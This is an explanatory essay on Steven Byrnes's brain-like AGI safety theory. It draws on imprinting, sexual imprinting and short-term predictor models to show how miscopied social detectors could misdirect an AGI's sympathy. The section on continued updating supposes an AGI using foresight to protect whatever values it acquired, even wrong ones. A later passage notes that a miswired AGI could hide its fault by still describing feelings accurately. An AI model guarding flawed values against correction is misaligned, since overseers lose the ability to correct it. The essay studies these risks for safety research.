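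Bateson and Horn built a neural-network model in which imprinting closes in this way, without a timer. Units that detect features such as colour and shape feed into recognition units, which in turn drive approach. When an object first appears, the most active recognition unit becomes linked to it and suppresses the others. A connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active, and weakens when only the receiving unit is. They made strengthening four times as powerful as weakening, so the first object gains an advantage that a second object has to gradually overcome. A later experiment with chicks gave an estimated ratio of 4.3 to 1, although the calculation assumes that the model is right.

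The thyroid hormone T3 also affects when a chick can imprint. Its level in the brain peaks around hatching and rises further during imprinting. Drugs that block the conversion of its precursor into T3 prevent imprinting, and *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* found that interfering with the supply before the chick hatches also impedes it. Chicks kept in the dark can no longer imprint by the fourth day, but an injection of T3 half an hour before training restores the ability on the fourth or sixth day. On the eighth day, the same injection works only if the chick has had an earlier dose. T3 can therefore open the period for imprinting and prolong it, but something else must eventually close it, and researchers haven't identified what.

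If no suitable object appears before then, the chick is left without an attachment. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, a philosophical paper, distinguishes this from cases where the usual cue belongs to something else and the animal imprints on the wrong object. Unlike the fixed window in Byrnes's sketch, a period that closes when learning succeeds gives some protection if no suitable object appears on the first day.

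A chick can switch its preference to a new object without losing its first attachment. In one experiment, chicks quickly became attached to a green or blue ball, then came to prefer the other ball after a long time with it. Nine hours with other chicks also weakened an attachment to an artificial object. But when chicks that had switched objects spent three days alone, their preference for the first one returned. Later work found the same return whichever object came first, so the chicks weren't simply going back to an object they liked better from the start.

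### Sheep with goat mothers

In sexual imprinting, early experience can also determine an animal's later choice of mate. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998) gave newborn lambs to goat mothers and newborn kids to sheep mothers (21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*). The young grew up in mixed groups, so the males saw plenty of their own species. As adults, the males still preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, even after three years living only with their own.

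Females were more flexible. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), a fuller account of this work, found that they switched to mating only with their own species within one to two years, although they kept some social interest in females of the other species. Castrating males within two days of birth made little difference, which suggests that any hormonal cause acts before or very soon after birth. Keith Kendrick has speculated that females are more adaptable because they form a wider variety of bonds. Since males and females with the same kind of upbringing differed in how far they could change, a copy of the template and the period would also need a setting for how easily later experience can replace the first object.

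Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, got a different result with males. They took lambs and kids from their mothers at birth and raised them in 15 mixed pairs, each isolated from other animals. At about eight months, the lambs spent their time near a pen of goats, as goats raised with goats did, and the kids likewise preferred sheep. After roughly 60 to 90 days in a flock of their own species, these preferences had reversed. The experiment measured time spent near other males rather than choice of mate, and the animals had grown up with a companion their own age rather than a mother. Either difference could explain why the preference was easier to change, and the bond with a mother may make it last.

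Different drives can take different objects from the same childhood. A male mallard that grows up with greylag goose parents and mallard siblings will flock with mallards but court greylags. Early company also affects helping, since rats that grow up with another strain will later help strangers of that strain. In an AGI with several social drives, finding that one has the right object would be weak evidence that the others do.

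### Artificial agents in a chick's world

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, so researchers can control everything a chick has ever seen. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University keeps chicks in chambers with display screens for walls and puts artificial agents in virtual copies of those chambers. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), each chick or agent saw one object turning through 60 degrees and then had to recognise it from new angles.

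Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether a general-purpose learner could learn a sense of shape from so little. They recorded 80,000 images from an agent moving around a virtual chamber that contained one rotating object. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, to treat images close together in time as similar. Untrained networks grouped new objects by colour, but after training they grouped them by shape, as chicks do. The sense of shape did not develop when the researchers restricted where the agent could look or move.

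At ten images a second, 80,000 images would take a little over two hours to view. A brain-like learner might therefore need very little experience to learn what its first object looks like. But these networks only learned to see and had no drive to approach the object, so the experiment supports the learning half of Byrnes's sketch but doesn't test the detector.

An innate face detector could work through the visual cortex only if the cortex's early responses develop in much the same way in every brain. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), networks trained on simulated prenatal input became sensitive to edges in their early layers and to shapes in later ones. This suggests that activity before birth could make those responses similar across brains.

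Other experiments raise the possibility that imprinting needs no social template. Agents in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) grew up alone with one object and learned to prefer it by colour and shape. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023), artificial fish with reinforcement learning and a built-in reward for curiosity came to prefer the kind of fish they had grown up with, as real fish do. If animals worked like this, engineers would have no social detector to miscopy, and the agent's social preferences would depend entirely on its upbringing. But chicks prefer heads and living motion before they have any visual experience, so these agents show only that some social preferences can form without a template, and a preference for staying close to a companion does not imply caring how it feels.

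### A sensitive period that opens during a software test

An invented case shows how imprinting could fail in an AGI, though Byrnes doesn't propose that an AGI should imprint. Suppose a team builds a brain-like robot whose Sympathy Reward will apply to whatever it imprints on. The team copies the learning rule correctly but uses a loose template that accepts any two dark spots above a third and anything that starts moving by itself. The robot is meant to imprint on the people who will look after it, but a configuration error opens the sensitive period during a software test.

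At the thousandfold speedup that Byrnes thinks possible, a gosling's three-hour imprinting period would last about 11 seconds and a chick's three-day period a little over four minutes, so a short test could contain either period in full.

| What the robot attaches to | Part played by the loose template | Part played by the early opening |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanical arm on the next bench | It accepts anything that moves by itself | The arm is the only thing moving during the test |
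| A cartoon face on a calibration chart | It accepts any face-like pattern | The chart is in front of the camera only during tests |
| The engineer and a progress bar, learned as one thing | It accepts the bar because the bar moves | The video feed switches between them every few seconds |
| One engineer and nobody else | None, since a strict template would accept her too | The other people arrive after the period has closed |
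| Anything orange, like the engineer's jacket | None, since she was a suitable object | The robot can't yet move its camera, so it learns her colour and not her shape |
| Nothing | None, since there is nothing to accept | The camera is off, and the period ends on a timer |

A stricter template would prevent only the first three errors. Opening the period on the right day would prevent all six if the room then contained people and few other things that fit the template. If it contained one carer and 19 faces on posters and screens, the robot would be in the same position as the chick among the polecats.

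The team could check for a mistake with a preference test, placing the arm on one side of the robot and a person on the other. Testing too soon might mislead them. A chick with 15 minutes' experience of an object will work to see a new one, and a robot with the same learning rule might go to the person only because she was unfamiliar. If the team retrained the robot, they would need to test it again after it had spent some time alone, because a chick's first attachment can return after a few days of isolation.

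### Human attachment

*Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* recounts that researchers who applied the study of animal behaviour to people once assumed that something like imprinting underlies human attachment. The early stages look alike, since newborn babies also turn towards faces and learn their mother's voice just by hearing it.

Human attachment resembles a chick's imprinting less in other ways. A newborn baby can't follow anyone, and most babies show a clear attachment to particular people only in the second half of their first year, after months of feeding, touch and play. They often become attached to several people, and children adopted after infancy can become attached to new parents. Other mammals may be poor models for human attachment too, even when they form strong family bonds. Ewes and lambs bond exclusively, but studies of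 sheep have not found the patterns of attachment that psychologists describe in children. A child raised in an institution with no steady carer may be the nearest human parallel to a chick kept in the dark, but the child has missed far more than the sight of an object.

The evidence for sexual imprinting is weaker in people than in sheep. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences* concludes that people attracted to the opposite sex imprint on their opposite-sex parent. It draws on a large study of men and an earlier study of female twins, with eye colour as the measure. The effect was absent when the parent seemed cold and unjustly punitive. This fits an older finding that young zebra finches imprint on the Bengalese finches that feed them, even with adults of their own species all around. But the human results are correlations, and a preference for a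 parent's eye colour is a much smaller effect than a ram's preference for goats.

If care matters this much to human bonds, a faithful copy of the human mechanism would be less likely than a copy of the chick's to bond to a mechanical arm in four minutes. It would also be harder to set up, because somebody would have to provide months of care, and engineers would have to decide what counts as feeding or comforting a machine.

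## How learning spreads or corrects a detector's errors

When a gosling follows a boot, its detector has made one mistake, which learning has made last. The same could happen to an AGI if it learns whom to care about from labels that its detectors supply (the second premise). Learning from faulty labels tends to average out mistakes that affect a different thing each time, but to preserve or enlarge mistakes that keep affecting the same thing.

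### The short-term predictor

In Byrnes's theory, this learning takes place in short-term predictors, supervised learners that anticipate a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. His post *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* (revised January 2026) gives an example from golf. If a shout of "Fore!" often comes half a second before something hits you in the face, you will soon flinch at the shout.

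A predictor has two inputs, a context and a supervisor, and one output, its prediction. The context is the information available to it, such as sights, sounds and learned concepts, much of which may be useless for the task. The supervisor is the signal it learns to predict, in this case the blow to the face. The difference between supervisor and output is the error, and the learning algorithm adjusts the predictor's connections to reduce this error. In the simplest version Byrnes describes, the algorithm finds context signals that tend to come 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal and connects them to the output.

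*Neuroscience of human social instincts* applies this to the fear of spiders. A detector in the brainstem fires at something that skitters, and the Steering Subsystem produces a jolt of arousal, which is the supervisor. The context is whatever the cortex represents at that moment, perhaps the spider's shape, the word "spider" and a corner of the basement. After some experience, any of these concepts can raise the predictor's output, which can trigger the jolt by itself. This would explain why people get nervous when told there is a spider behind them, even though no detector has fired. Similarly, the thought of a friend could raise the conspecific flag in an empty room.

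A detector works from birth, while a predictor has to learn. But a predictor can learn cues that no ancestor met, such as the entrance to a cave where you keep bumping your head, and it can respond to concepts that the genes can't locate. It also learns faster than a reinforcement learner would, because its training signal shows what the output should have been, while a reward shows only how well things went. An AGI with such a predictor would learn a wrong label as fast as a right one.

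Byrnes guesses that most of the relevant predictors are in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, all deep in the forebrain. He is much surer that they exist than of where they are. Other researchers have proposed that crude innate cues could teach more complex concepts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2012 computational model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which an infant starts with a simple detector for "movers", things that make other things move. The model labels the likely source of the movement as a hand. It then learns to tell where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to turn towards hands. A ball that knocks over a cup would presumably count as a mover too, but in most homes hands move far more things than balls do.

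### What a faulty detector teaches

A toy rule shows what a predictor learns from a detector that makes mistakes. Let w be the strength of the link between one concept, such as "doll", and the predictor's output. Each time the agent encounters a doll, the rule updates the link:

w ← w + α(flag − w)

Here flag is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Each encounter moves w a fraction α of the way towards the value of flag. If the detector fires in a fraction p of the encounters with a concept, the average change in w is α(p − w), which is zero only when w equals p. So w settles near p and fluctuates randomly around it.

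If a detector fires on dolls 60 per cent of the time, the learned value for "doll" approaches 0.6. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and an initial value w of zero, the average value is 0.39 after ten encounters and just under 0.6 after fifty, and a thousand more encounters barely change it. The learner reproduces the error because its labels come from the detector, so extra experience only makes its estimate of the detector's behaviour more accurate.

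Giving the predictor better initial values wouldn't help for long. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that genes might set some of a predictor's initial connections, so that it worked tolerably at birth and improved later. Byrnes doubts that any part of the human brain does this, and adds that the predictor would still need a supervisor. In the toy rule, each encounter multiplies the starting value's influence by 1 − α. With α at 0.1, about half a per cent of that influence remains after fifty encounters. If engineers started an AGI with a value of 0 for "doll" and 1 for "person", those settings would fade if the detector kept supplying labels.

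The value also depends on whether the predictor learns equally from both kinds of error. Byrnes notes that a predictor may have one learning rate for predicting too little and another for predicting too much. If α₊ applies when the detector fires and α₋ when it stays silent, w settles at

w = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

If the two rates are equal, the value is p. If α₊ is four times α₋, the ratio of strengthening to weakening that Bateson and Horn chose for their imprinting model, the value for "doll" rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. If the ratio is reversed, the value falls to about 0.27. DeepMind and collaborators found evidence from dopamine neurons that the brain has predictors with various ratios, at least for reward. So an engineer could copy the detector perfectly and still build an AGI that reacts too strongly to dolls because the predictor's learning rates are wrong.

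### Scattered errors and repeated ones

The surroundings in which an agent learns matter as much as the detector's accuracy. A hypothetical detector might fire in 95 per cent of the moments when a person is present and in 2 per cent of all others. In a busy home where a person is present in 1,000 of every 10,000 moments, it would fire in 950 of those 1,000 and in 180 of the other 9,000, so about 84 per cent of its firings would be correct.

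In a warehouse where people are present only 0.1 per cent of the time, fewer than 5 per cent of the same detector's firings would be correct. In 100,000 moments, it would fire about 95 times at people and 1,998 times at other things.

These percentages don't directly determine w for "person". If the agent already has a separate concept of a person, w will settle at 0.95 in both places, because the detector fires in 95 per cent of the moments when that concept applies. The danger is greatest before the agent has formed such a concept. If the detector directs the agent's early attention, as Conspec may do in babies, an agent that started in the warehouse would spend most of that attention on things that aren't people.

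The effect of the false alarms then depends on how they are distributed. If they are spread thinly over thousands of objects, each of which sets off the detector 2 per cent of the time, each object's concept ends up with a value of 0.02, so learning has filtered out most of the error. But suppose every false alarm comes from one safety poster, which is in view in 2 per cent of the moments without people and sets off the detector every time. The value for "poster" then settles at 1, higher than the value for "person". The two detectors have the same overall accuracy, so an engineer who measured only that could not tell which AGI would care about a poster.

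Learning can also spread an error to things that never set off the detector. A real predictor would receive many concepts at once, and a simple version might add up their values and correct them all with one shared prediction error. If the agent only saw the doll in its box, the values of "doll" and "box" would rise together from zero to 0.3 each, where their sum reaches 0.6. An empty box would then produce half the effect of the doll in its box.

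Further experience could correct the value for "box". If the agent often saw the box empty and the detector did not fire, that value would fall to zero, and the value for "doll" would rise to 0.6 to make up the difference. No amount of such experience would correct the value for "doll", because the detector does fire at the doll.

The same arithmetic can undo a useful generalisation. For example, a colleague might always wear a full-face respirator, so that a detector relying on faces never fires at him. When he first arrives, the AGI classes him as a person and the predictor outputs 0.95. Each encounter then produces an error because the detector doesn't fire. Encounters with other people keep the value for "person" close to 0.95, so the value for this colleague falls towards −0.95 until the two cancel out. The AGI still classes him as a person, but the predictor has learned to output about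 zero for him.

### When a silent detector counts as evidence

So far the toy rule has counted every moment the detector doesn't fire as evidence that no one is there, which can't be right when you're thinking about an absent person. Suppose you are with your sister during only one in ten of your thoughts about her, and the detector fires in 95 per cent of those. If its not firing during the other nine counted as evidence, the value for "sister" would settle at 0.095, and people who moved abroad would soon stop having social reactions to their families back home.

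Byrnes's theory avoids this through what he calls defer-to-predictor mode. When the Steering Subsystem has no strong evidence of its own, the predictor's output determines the reaction. That reaction then serves as the supervisory signal, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. In the toy rule, flag equals w, so the error is zero and w stays the same. It changes only in override mode, when the Steering Subsystem has direct evidence and sets the reaction itself.

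This also preserves mistakes. Once an agent reacts to the idea of a doll, just thinking about dolls won't weaken the reaction. If the detector's failure to fire never counted as evidence, the problem would be worse, because only firings would change w, and each would push it closer to 1. After fifty encounters with a doll, thirty of which set off the detector, w would be about 0.96 rather than 0.6. Anything that occasionally set off the detector would eventually have nearly the same w as a person.

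An override in the opposite direction could correct this. The psychiatrist David Burns had a fear of heights in high school, until a teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared for good. Byrnes suggests that a circuit in Burns's brainstem eventually shut off the fear because nothing was happening, and that the shut-off gave the predictor a new label. It isn't known whether the conspecific flag has a comparable override that could correct a predictor that misclassifies a doll as a person.

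Engineers would have to decide when the predictor should learn from the detector's failure to fire. If it always does, the doll's value stays at 0.6 and the empty box's falls to zero, but the values of absent relatives also fall, and the predictor learns to treat the colleague in the respirator as an exception. If it never does, the relatives and the colleague keep their values, but so does the box, and the doll's value rises. Byrnes's compromise is for the predictor to learn only when the agent is attending to what its senses detect. This preserves the sister's value but not the colleague's, because the AGI is looking at him when the detector fails to fire.

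### Attention gating

Attention also determines which thought receives the label. In Byrnes's example, a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. The detector responds correctly to the spider, but if the person's attention doesn't jump to it, the label goes to the thought of Taylor Swift.

Byrnes thinks an orienting reflex prevents this by turning the eyes, head and body towards the spider and forcing attention onto what the eyes see. During a daydream, some visual areas of the cortex are largely disconnected from the eyes, so a person can picture a dress while looking at a swamp. When attention shifts to the outside world, those areas have to settle on an interpretation that fits the incoming image. The daydream ends, and the predictor learns from thoughts about the spider instead.

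The second part of the mechanism is a variable learning rate, which in Byrnes's scheme is zero for this predictor unless the agent is attending to what it sees. The predictor still produces an output during memories and daydreams, so remembering a spider can be frightening, but the memory doesn't change what the predictor has learned. Byrnes also uses variable learning rates in his account of how people read one another's feelings.

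On Byrnes's account, people lose touch with their surroundings whenever they imagine something, which may seem implausible. He replies that attention can switch within a fraction of a second and that people are bad at noticing the gaps. In experiments on change blindness, for instance, viewers miss large changes to a scene in front of them. He also allows that some visual areas may follow the eyes while others follow a memory. These points make the mechanism plausible but don't confirm it. He suspects that the chemical messenger acetylcholine helps control both attention and the learning rate, but says he doesn't know the details.

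In a copied circuit, the gate can fail even when the detector works. Suppose an AGI works on invoices all day and, because its gate is broken, keeps thinking about them when someone walks in. If the face detector fires during 30 per cent of its invoice work, "invoice" will acquire a value of 0.3, half that of the doll. Testing only the detector would not reveal the fault. The error would also be systematic, because the AGI would attach value to whatever it usually thinks about when people are present.

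Speed could cause the same failure. If an AGI thought a thousand times faster than a person but its camera and detector were not sped up, a detector that took a twentieth of a second to respond would deliver its label after the equivalent of 50 seconds of human thought. By then the AGI might have thought about several other things. The designers would have to delay the learning or keep a record of what the AGI was thinking when the image arrived.

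Even with a working gate, the predictor doesn't get a fair sample of the world, because the agent partly controls what it attends to. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that "generalization" is too simple a word for how concern extends to new beings, because people are always deciding, mostly without realising it, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and they lean towards whichever feels better. In the toy rule, w settles at the detector's firing rate over the moments the agent attended to, and an agent that found a group of people unpleasant to think about would gather few labels from them.

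### The case that innate detectors matter little

All this assumes that the detectors' labels strongly influence what an agent comes to care about. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain as a universal learning machine, thinks their role is small. In an exchange with Byrnes, he argued that most of what people do is explained by one general learning system, driven mainly by curiosity, altruism and empowerment (the tendency to seek influence over what happens next).

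Cannell accepts that babies may have simple innate detectors for faces and speech, but thinks these only speed up learning a little. Babies spend much of their time near people who are talking, so any competent learner would form a model of speech from what it heard. He points out that machine-learning systems already do this. Once a child has a model of other people, its search for influence gives it a reason to learn how to affect them, and he thinks the wish for status follows from that. He expects an early AGI to absorb its values from human culture in a similar way, so its values would fall within the wide range that people already have.

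Byrnes first replies that curiosity needs something to direct it towards people. A curious agent could spend forever studying the colours of pebbles, or Rule 110, a very simple computer program that generates endlessly complicated patterns. He thinks detectors for faces and voices provide that direction. Cannell answers that an agent seeking influence over the world would avoid this problem, since running Rule 110 in its head changes nothing outside it. Cannell's answer is somewhat persuasive, and a baby who depends on adults for everything has good reason to study them even without a face detector.

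Byrnes also replies that a good model of people, however an agent acquires it, doesn't give the agent a reason to care about them, as high-functioning sociopaths show. Cannell largely agrees. He grants that altruism depends on some innate circuitry, that designers could build a capable AGI without it, and that this circuitry is probably more fragile than curiosity. He adds that the circuitry must connect with the learned model of other minds.

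That concession brings back the symbol grounding problem, because something must find the learned model before altruism can connect with it. Cannell's argument is strong against the claim that an AGI needs innate detectors to understand people, but much weaker against the claim that it needs accurate labels to care about the right people. If he is right that understanding doesn't require innate detectors, a miscopied detector would do little damage to the AGI's knowledge but could still misdirect its sympathy.

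Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Byrnes that the genome can't locate a learned concept in the brain. Byrnes proposes the short-term predictor to address this difficulty. Turner concludes from the same difficulty that most human values must form through learning, shaped by fairly simple built-in rewards.

Turner and Byrnes both expect an adult's values to be mostly learned, with innate circuits playing a part in the learning. They differ in emphasis, which affects how much a copying error matters. A bad detector is only one influence among many if values grow out of many rewards and experiences over a long time. But if a few social circuits supply most of the labels for compassion, a single bad detector could misdirect all of it.

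Children might also learn kindness from culture without any rewards. One suggestion, which draws on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's theory of "cognitive gadgets", is that they absorb it from a society that takes it for granted, much as they absorb grammar. Byrnes objects that no society takes kindness for granted in that sense, because everyone knows that it's possible to be cruel or to lie. He argues that people will keep choosing kindness only if they want to be kind. Culture could still influence those wants, as when a child takes up skateboarding because the children she admires do it. But in his account, that influence depends on innate social drives, including the wish to be like people one admires.

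Evidence from babies can't easily settle this dispute. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, so a social response at that age may be learned even if every baby has it. A better test would be to give artificial agents the same learning algorithm and the same companions but different detectors, and then measure whom they helped. The experiments with agents in virtual chick chambers come closest so far, but those agents had no drive to help anyone.

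### Updating for ever or stopping

Even if a detector works well at first, its designers have to decide how long its labels should keep shaping the agent's gut reactions to its own ideas. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and finds both continuing and stopping hard to accept.

If the detector keeps supplying labels, they will eventually stop tracking what they were meant to track. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once something optimises for it. New technology alone can cause the problem, even if the detector itself doesn't change. Suppose an AGI has learned a value of 0.95 for "person", and a company then begins to sell household robots with lifelike faces. If these robots fit the detector's template and it fires at them 99 per cent of the time, the value for "household robot" will settle at 0.99, higher than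 the value for people.

If learning stops before the robots arrive, that particular mistake can't happen. But a brain-like AGI keeps learning about the world, and the concepts attached to its old reactions can change in meaning. It may come to think about people as patterns of information or collections of cells, and use its earlier concept of a person less and less. Its sympathy would still be attached to the earlier concept, so the new ways of thinking might never trigger that sympathy.

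Byrnes borrows an illustration from Wei Dai, who has written about how such changes affect human values. Dai considers the loss of faith in God a mild case, because someone who stops believing still sees a world of self, other people and inanimate matter. A description of the world purely in terms of microscopic particles is much further from the worldview in which that person's values formed. An AGI could reach such a description just by thinking, with no change in its surroundings.

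A slower learning rate α only postpones the problem. When α is 0.1, the value for "household robot" gets halfway to its final level in about seven encounters, and when α is 0.001, it takes about 700. The slower AGI would also take a hundred times as long to correct a label that was wrong from the start.

Byrnes describes a related "value drift dilemma" about explicit values. If designers lock in the belief that torture is bad, they rule out some kinds of moral growth and may build something brittle. If they lock nothing in, they can't predict what the AGI will want after its knowledge and technology have changed. He says he used to reject one plan because of the first problem, switch to another, and then reject that one because of the second. Engineers who write the labels themselves face the same choice.

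He now leans towards continued updating in both cases, mainly because people already live that way. He would also have the AGI work on the safety problem before it has developed much new technology, and he hopes it would use foresight to protect the values it cares about.

That preference is easier to defend for an accurate detector than for a miscopied one. People keep learning from their detectors too, but nearly everyone around them has the same ones, so others can object when someone comes to care about the wrong thing. An AGI with a miscopied detector would keep learning from the detector's faulty signals. If it used foresight to protect whatever it had come to care about, it would protect the doll as carefully as the child.

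## Reading another's feelings: the empathy trigger and its parts

Compassion depends on detecting both that a person is present and how that person feels, but a face detector can register only their presence. Byrnes proposes that people read each other's feelings through their own. In his account, when you think about someone else's stress, the concept you learned for your own stress activates for a fraction of a second, and an innate circuit detects it. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. The mechanism is a hypothesis, and nobody has located its several parts in a brain.

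### How Zoe's stress becomes a signal

Byrnes's account relies on interoception, the sense of the body's own state, including heartbeat, pain, temperature and, in his usage, the pleasure of gentle stroking. The cortex learns concepts for these feelings just as it learns concepts for chairs and spiders. Your concepts for feelings have to match the signals from your body while you attend to how you feel, but not when your attention is elsewhere.

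Suppose you are relaxed and your colleague Zoe walks in looking tense. In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the process runs like this:

1. A detector for faces or voices fires and raises the conspecific flag. A short-term predictor can also raise it when you merely think of Zoe.
2. The flag pulls your attention towards Zoe and away from your own bodily feelings.
3. Your feeling concepts no longer have to match your body, so they settle on whatever best fits the rest of your thoughts. You are thinking about Zoe, so the concept of stress becomes active.
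4. A short-term predictor that has learned which concepts go with your own stress responds to the active concept.
5. A gate, open only while the flag is up, lets the predictor's output through to a part of the Steering Subsystem that treats it as another person's state.

The third step needs a link between Zoe's face and the concept of stress. Byrnes gave a reader the example of smiling to explain such links. You often smile when you feel pleasure, so your cortex learns to associate the two. When you later see Zoe smile, that association activates the concept of pleasure.

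Byrnes calls the predictor in the fourth step an "interoceptive concept finder". He compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool AI researchers use to find which activity in a neural network corresponds to something they can measure. The cortex can already anticipate your own stress, but its concepts have no labels that the Steering Subsystem can read. The predictor supplies such a label.

This predictor learns only while you attend to your own feelings. Byrnes gives the example of reading a novel whose hero is in a rage. Your concept of rage is active as you read, but your body shows at most mild anger. If the predictor learned from that moment, it would learn that rage goes with a fairly calm body. So it must not update at such moments, though it can still respond.

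Social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your Steering Subsystem can't use that information, because it has signals for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps but none for saxophones.

Byrnes concedes that "simulation" may be too grand a word for a learned association between Zoe and stress. The process also differs from everyday empathy. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes it as fast and involuntary, and as leading to hostile reactions as well as kind ones.

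### What Byrnes changed in 2026

The 2024 post already contained most of these steps, but Byrnes reworked them in April and May 2026. He renamed the conspecific flag the "social attention reflex" because the old name suggested a lasting state, and he now thinks of it as more like a startle. The difference matters to anyone copying the mechanism, because a state could stay on throughout a conversation, while a reflex has to fire repeatedly, perhaps once a second or more. Byrnes still guesses that it belongs to the medial preoptic area, but if that is wrong, he no longer considers the middle of the hypothalamus more likely than its sides.

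In 2024, Byrnes used the example of Zoe, a tyrannical boss, to describe two predictors. One learned to predict, from the sight of her, that a conversation with her would be stressful for you. The other, an earlier version of the concept finder, responded when she seemed stressed herself. Byrnes still believes in both, but his main argument now needs only the second.

He also removed the example of a spider interrupting a daydream about Taylor Swift. He stands by the idea behind it but now thinks he described the example poorly and in part incorrectly. He also cut a long argument that the brainstem has its own detector for eye contact. His explanation of the wish for approval now relies on a simpler observation about when the circuit fires.

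### The compassion circuit

Knowing that Zoe is stressed doesn't yet give you a reason to help her. Byrnes suggests a further circuit in the Steering Subsystem, the "compassion / spite circuit", which turns her apparent pleasure or displeasure into reward or punishment for you. He draws it as boxes and arrows. A crude simplification is

r = f · s · a · p

where r is the reward. The flag f is 1 when it is up and 0 otherwise, as c was in the toy formula for sympathy. The sign s runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to +1 for a close friend. The arousal a runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much seems to be at stake for you in the encounter. The perceived pleasure p runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight.

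Suppose Zoe is a good friend (s = 0.8), the meeting matters moderately (a = 0.5) and she seems upset (p = −0.6). With the flag up, r is −0.24, a mild punishment. If you reassure her and p rises to 0.2, r rises by 0.32 to 0.08. If she were your boss as well as your friend, a might be 1, which would double the original punishment. If she were an enemy (s = −0.8) and a were still 0.5, her original distress would give you a reward of 0.24.

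With the same numbers, you could get three quarters of the benefit of helping Zoe, without the effort, if you stopped thinking about her, because the flag would drop and r would go to zero. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses this weakness. Byrnes thinks people do this often, as when someone drops a friend who is always miserable, but he is puzzled that they don't always do it. The reasons he suggests include pride in being compassionate, anxiety that keeps attention on a problem, love, and a separate drive to seek company. An engineer who copied only the compassion circuit would leave out most of these, and the resulting AGI might readily avoid noticing suffering.

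Multiplication is an approximation. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant on its own, as when someone feels overwhelmed. The value of *a* also has to come from your own reaction to Zoe, not from your reading of her reaction. An AGI whose copy of the trigger confused the two would care most about whoever was most agitated.

The friend-or-enemy sign is the least developed part. Byrnes imagines two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as those for hunger and fullness do, and leaves most of their inputs to other social instincts. One input might be whether thinking about a person feels good, so someone who feeds you when you are hungry would gradually register as more of a friend.

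### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

The formula does not represent whom Zoe is thinking about. Byrnes still distinguishes four kinds of reward from this one circuit by sorting the occasions when it fires.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking of you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

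Approval Reward arises because the flag tends to go up when the other person is probably thinking about you. For example, it goes up repeatedly when Zoe greets you, talks to you or stares at you across a room. If she looks pleased at those moments, she is often pleased with you. The brain's learning algorithm strengthens whatever concept was active just before the reward, which is likely to be "Zoe is pleased with me". *Social drives 1* adds that such a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward.

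The balance between the two drives would then depend on when the detectors fire. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe, who barely reacts to distant voices or people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Most of her rewards arrive while someone is attending to her, so she grows up wanting approval more than she wants others to be happy. Suppose 90 of every 100 firings come at such moments. If an engineer made the detectors more sensitive to people in the background, that number might fall to 30, and the same reward circuit would produce a more compassionate and less vain agent.

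A reader asked how a brainstem that doesn't understand speech could recognise that Zoe was trying to get a person's attention. Byrnes answered that the causation runs the other way. People's brains react to loud, high or nearby sounds and to waving hands, and Zoe has learned from experience to use those sounds and gestures. If "hey" fails, she says it louder or pokes you. People would presumably learn what worked on an AGI in the same way. If its detectors had odd triggers, some would use them to win its sympathy.

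### When one part fails

If the flag is never set, r is zero however miserable Zoe is. Byrnes thinks this happens in people who focus on someone's deformities instead of their face, or who see a person as an automaton. An AGI with this problem could still describe her misery accurately, because the failure is in the link between its understanding and its reward, so asking it how people feel would not reveal the failure.

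A flag that stays up does less obvious damage by keeping the concept finder from learning. The finder learns only while the agent attends to its own feelings, and the flag draws attention away from them. An AGI that talked to people without a break from the moment it was switched on might never learn to recognise its own feelings, and so be unable to recognise other people's.

If the flag works but attention stays on the agent's own body, the gate opens and the predictor's output reflects the agent's mood instead of Zoe's. An agent in pain would register everyone as suffering, and could make their apparent pain go away by relieving its own. A contented agent would register everyone as content, even if its world model included Zoe having just lost her job.

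Partial failure may be more likely and harder to catch. Suppose 30 per cent of the reading comes from the agent's mood and 70 per cent from Zoe's. If Zoe is mildly unhappy at −0.3 and the agent is very happy at 0.9, the reading is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.06, so she appears slightly pleased. If the agent is in a neutral mood, the reading is −0.21, which has the right sign. Engineers would have to vary the agent's mood when testing to find the fault.

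The learning rate can also be wrong. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) uses tofu and feta to explain how continuous learning can remove empathy. A child who loves tofu may feel well disposed towards feta at first because the two look alike, but the feeling lasts only until the first bite. "Me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are also alike, but I taste the tofu only in the first case, and a brain that can tell the two foods apart can tell these situations apart as well. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the enjoyment would soon fade because the sight brings no hug.

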